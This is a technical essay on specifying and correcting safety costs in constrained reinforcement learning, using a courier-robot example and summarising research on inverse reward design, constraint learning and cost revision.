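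The same check works on the courier's weighted reward. With λ = 50, the robot would take a route worth 10 rather than stay at the depot even if one trip in five ended in a collision, a rate few owners would accept if they saw it written down.

The low collision penalties may have had a practical purpose. When the penalty is huge, a learner that still drives badly can end up not moving at all. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers can start from a competent policy, or start with a small collision weight and raise it to its proper value as the car improves. Either way, the final reward should reflect the risk that people would accept on a real road.

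All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably. This method tests the reward with one algorithm in one simulator, and a reward that favours crashing can go undetected as long as the car happens not to crash. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that designers of driving systems pay too little attention to reward design.

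### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example for the courier | Harm that the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted hazard | The cost ignores pedestrians whom the robot forces into the road | Any amount |
| Stand-in for harm | The bumper registers hard knocks but not gentle ones | Any number of gentle knocks |
| Wrong limit | The owner accepts 0.04 collisions a day but enters 0.04 per trip | Ten times too many, at ten trips a day |
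| Frozen classifier outside its training data | A camera model trained in summer rates an icy path as clear | Skids and falls on ice |

An omitted hazard is the hardest error to correct, because no weight on the safety term can make up for it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, a 2026 paper on agents that train inside a learned model, gives an example with two actions. The safe action has no reward and no cost, while the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1. The unsafe event is missing from the model's training data, so the model predicts a cost of zero for both actions, and the agent picks the unsafe one. Real violations raise the cost multiplier with every update, but it multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so the agent's choice never changes.

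In that example, the sensor at least recorded the violations, so designers can notice a problem when the multiplier keeps climbing without any effect. This warning is ambiguous, since Roy and colleagues saw the same climb when they gave an agent a requirement it could not meet. If the sensor misses the hazard as well, designers don't get even this warning.

Stand-ins for harm are common because they are easier to measure. California requires companies to report how far their test cars travel between disengagements, when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a driver who intervenes early shortens this distance while preventing collisions. Training to increase the distance would therefore reward intervening late. Of the 19 papers they reviewed, 13 rewarded following rules of thumb such as staying in the middle of the lane. One penalised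 changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving erratically.

Counting a harm twice can also distort a safety cost. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, damage to the car counts under both terms, while injury to a pedestrian counts only under the first.

### Why optimisation makes small errors worse

A constrained agent can usually get more reward by causing as much harm as its constraint allows. The best policy is therefore often exactly at the limit, where even a slight underestimate of the safety cost leads to a violation.

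Suppose the courier's bumper misses a fifth of the collisions in the crowded yard, so the short route appears to have a collision rate of 0.08 instead of 0.10. Training against the limit of 0.04 then raises the share of trips by the short route from 33 to 43 per cent. The overall measured rate is 0.04, but the true rate is 0.049. A robot with the same faulty bumper that always took the long route would stay within the limit, because the true rate there is only 0.01.

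Choosing among noisy estimates adds a second error. Suppose two routes both have a true collision rate of 0.04, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.03 or 0.05, so each is right on average. An agent that picks the route with the lower estimate will still underestimate the collision rate, at 0.035 on average, because the lower estimate is 0.03 unless both are 0.05. With ten such routes, the lowest estimate would nearly always be 0.03. Byrnes and Younger warned of the same effect in planners that search inside a learned world model.

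Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested the cost critics of two of the standard algorithms, CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, by comparing their predictions with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. The critics consistently underestimated the cost, so dangerous actions with high rewards looked safe enough to take.

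Their remedy keeps a memory of recent states in which the agent incurred a cost. When the agent enters a similar state, the algorithm adds an extra cost that grows with the similarity, and it shrinks this extra cost if the critic starts to overestimate. This substantially reduced violations during training while keeping reward about the same. The method can correct the critic's predictions of costs that the agent has already incurred, but it cannot detect a harm to which the cost function assigns zero cost.

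### Treating the stated objective as evidence

An agent could also doubt the objective it receives. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. The probability that the true reward has weights w is then proportional to

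P(w) · exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of candidate w before seeing the written reward. φ lists how much of each feature, such as grass or dirt, the agent would meet if it followed the written reward in training. β represents the designer's competence, and Z(w) prevents a candidate from gaining an advantage just by scoring everything highly.

If the training environment contains no lava, the entry for lava in φ is zero and the lava weight drops out of the formula. The probability of each possible value of that weight therefore stays the same. The agent can work out from this that the designer's omission of lava is not evidence about how good or bad lava is.

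That uncertainty helps only if the agent plans cautiously. Suppose the courier robot's owner wrote its reward in summer and did not think of ice. After a frost, an icy shortcut scores 8 by the written reward and the long route scores 6. If crossing ice could truly add anything from −20 to 20 to the shortcut's score, with high and low values equally likely, the shortcut is still worth 8 on average, and a robot that plans for the average takes it. A robot that plans for the worst case values the shortcut at −12 and takes the long route.

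Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps. The training map had only dirt, grass and a target, while lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. An agent that followed the reward exactly as written often drove through the lava. The cautious agent reliably avoided it when each terrain had its own indicator. It also did well when each square was represented by a list of 50 numbers and the designer had fitted the reward directly to samples of the three known terrains.

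Both agents did much worse when a classifier labelled the terrain first. The classifier had only the labels dirt, grass and target, so it had to give one of them to each lava square, and on many maps it labelled at least one lava square as a target. Uncertainty about the weights helps little if the label is already wrong, which is a strong reason to build cautious agents on raw observations where possible.

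The drawback is that the agent avoids everything unfamiliar, even something good like a pot of gold. Planning for the worst case also needs a reference point, because which case is worst depends on where the designer sets zero. Comparing each plan with typical behaviour in training worked best in these tests, but the test maps closely resembled the training map. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists the choice of reference point among its planning options, along with whether to apply the worst case to each state or to a whole run.

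The original method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this assumption, requiring only a starting distribution over possible rewards and a workable way to update it. Neither version can recover a reward that has zero probability in its starting distribution. These experiments concern whole rewards, but the argument applies equally to a cost with a missing term.

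### Learning constraints from demonstrations

People often obey safety rules that nobody has written down, so another approach infers the rules from their behaviour. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, look for rewarding behaviour that an expert could have chosen but did not. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) sets out the procedure as two alternating steps:

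1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint.
2. Find the constraint c that best separates that policy π from the expert π_E, by maximising J_c(π) − J_c(π_E).

Experts leave most things undone for reasons unrelated to safety. A courier who never cuts through the yard may be protecting pedestrians, or may drive a van too wide for the gate. Kim, Swamy and colleagues warn that the method tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. They use demonstrations of several tasks in the same environment, because behaviour that appears safe in one task can correct an excessive ban inferred from another.

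*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) presents a method for learning rules that people can read. A decision tree draws boxes around the expert's speeds, positions and sensor readings, and the algorithm forbids whatever lies outside them. In a simple navigation example, one rule gives the boundaries of a forbidden rectangle on the map. After training an agent under these rules, the method deletes the ones the agent rarely broke, assuming that an agent seeking reward will repeatedly break the real constraints.

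They also moved rules between tasks. In the table, a simulated robot either drives to a goal or pushes a box to one, avoiding hazards in both tasks.

| Rules learned from | Task | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driving | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Pushing | Driving | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Pushing | Pushing | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Driving | Pushing | 0.6 | 54.5 |

Rules learned on the pushing task were so strict that the robot hardly ever reached its goal, while rules learned on the driving task doubled the safety cost on the pushing task. These results suggest that learned safety costs don't transfer easily between tasks, though they transferred better between two kinds of robot on the same task.

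Deleting rarely broken rules is risky if the task term is also learned. An agent may obey a rule because breaking it earns nothing under the current reward. If designers retrain the reward model and breaking the rule starts to earn reward, the deleted rule can't prevent it.

Most methods of this kind also need examples of unsafe behaviour, or let the agent explore and cause some. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. The method learns a model of how the robot moves near the demonstrated paths, then uses it to generate variations that would have earned more reward. It treats these variations as probable violations, because a good expert would have taken such a path if it were allowed. It also applies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which state that if a small change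 to an optimal plan would raise the reward, some constraint must be blocking that change. In simulation, the method recovered constraints more accurately than earlier offline methods and produced safer policies.

All this assumes that the expert is nearly optimal and, in the main version, that the reward is known. If the courier's learned reward mistakenly gives 10 for leaving parcels at the wrong door and human couriers never do so, the algorithm will infer a constraint against the wrong door, which would correct the task reward by accident. But it would also forbid harmless behaviour that the reward overrates in the same way.

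*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses excessive caution by scoring each action on both expected reward and estimated safety. The agent accepts some potentially unsafe steps in exchange for reward, which brings back the kind of trade-off that a constraint is meant to prevent.

### Learning constraints from comparisons

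People find it easier to compare two runs than to demonstrate a safe one. But a safety limit applies to the average cost, and comparisons mainly show which runs have higher costs, not how much higher. Suppose the limit is an average of 5 per run, and nine runs in ten have a cost of 2 while the tenth has a cost of 50. The average is 6.8, which is over the limit. A learned cost that gives the tenth run a score of 10 would still rank every run correctly and mark the right one as unsafe, but its average would be 2.8, which is within the limit.

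In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue that this pattern is typical because one accident often leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to have another accident on the next step. They found that the standard comparison formula, which Christiano and colleagues used for rewards, spreads costs too evenly and underestimates the average cost.

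Their correction adds a "dead zone". People compare runs and also label each one safe or unsafe. Training then pushes the score of an unsafe run above a margin δ instead of just above zero, which stretches the upper end of the scale. The true costs and rewards on three navigation tasks were as follows.

| Task and cost limit | True cost known: cost / reward | With dead zone: cost / reward | Standard formula: cost / reward |
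|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 / 23.5 | 18.5 / 23.4 | 27.0 / 24.3 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 / 4.8 | 34.9 / 3.2 | 41.9 / 4.1 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 / 9.0 | 37.5 / 8.7 | 50.8 / 9.0 |

The average cost with the dead zone was within the limit on these tasks and on three walking tasks, while the standard formula exceeded the limit on five of the six. The margin δ has to be chosen carefully, because the correction was too weak at δ = 0.1 and the agent became too cautious at δ = 2. Li and colleagues also tried giving the standard formula a stricter limit. That reduced the true cost but left a worse balance between cost and reward, and in practice designers would not know how much stricter to make the limit.

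### Adapting to a changed cost

After an error in the cost is found, the agent still has to learn a new policy. An ordinary cost critic combines which states the agent is likely to visit and what each state costs into a single estimate, so changing the cost makes its predictions obsolete.

Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, keep the two apart. Their method, SafeDSR, predicts the future cost of action a in state s as

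K(s, a) = w_c · M(s, a)

where M(s, a) summarises the situations that the agent will probably meet afterwards and w_c holds the cost of each feature of those situations. If the cost changes, the designer can refit w_c from labelled examples and leave M alone.

In one experiment, an agent learned to cross a simulated room with costly areas arranged in a diamond. When the pattern was changed to a large square, refitting the cost and reward weights was enough to redirect the agent. In a harsher test, the safe and costly areas were swapped, and the agent still found a workable path. Pretraining the features on random observations of the whole room helped. Without it, the features poorly described places the agent had always avoided, and further training of the full network sometimes made matters worse.

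The quick fix has limits. M describes where the old policy would go, so a large change in behaviour eventually requires retraining M. The tests used only small grid worlds, and Girstl and colleagues say the method is hard to scale to situations that simple features cannot describe. SafeDSR shortens the time between finding an error and acting on it, but someone still has to find the error and supply the new costs.

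### Fixed, learned and revised costs

A fixed cost cannot drift, but if it is wrong, the agent's experience cannot correct it. Learning the cost allows it to improve, though it can also learn errors from the feedback it is trained on. In a small direct comparison by Li and colleagues, an agent whose cost model was frozen before policy training exceeded its limit on both tasks tested, with an average cost of 22.7 against a limit of 20 and 37.5 against a limit of 35. When people labelled a few new runs during training, the costs fell to 18.5 and 34.9.

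The improvement relied on accurate labels, which Li and colleagues assume. Their algorithm adjusts the dead zone until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share people report. If tired labellers missed half the unsafe runs, this adjustment would make the cost model more lenient.

Designers can avoid both extremes by freezing the cost during each round of training and revising it only between rounds, with a person's approval. Safe RLHF already replaces its cost model between rounds. A reviewer can read Baert and colleagues' rules and restore one that the algorithm deleted by mistake. Knox and colleagues recommend running their checks on learned rewards too, and a reviewer could use them to reject any new cost that ranks a crash above staying parked. With a method like SafeDSR, an approved change could take effect without retraining the agent from scratch.

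Another safeguard is to use the higher of the learned cost and the written cost at each step. This combined cost is never lower than the written cost, so any policy that keeps its average within the limit also keeps the average written cost within the limit. Errors in the learned cost can then make the agent too cautious, but they cannot cancel a rule that people wrote, which only a person could decide to remove.

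Anyone who revises a safety cost should also reconsider its limit. If the courier's owner extends the cost from collisions to near misses as well, the limit of 0.04 per trip becomes much stricter, and the robot may stop delivering. The owner may then be tempted to raise the limit until deliveries resume, without checking how many of the permitted events are collisions. If collisions and near misses have separate costs, each with its own limit, the owner sets the permitted collision rate directly.

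Slow revision also leaves errors in the safety cost for longer. If the cost omits a hazard that occurs once in 1,000 trips, the courier robot needs about 3,000 trips to have a 95 per cent chance of encountering it at least once. At ten trips a day, that takes ten months, and learning the cost only from the robot's own accidents would not shorten the delay. Demonstrations and checks on paper can reveal some omissions before the first accident, so they are worth doing even when designers plan to revise the cost later.
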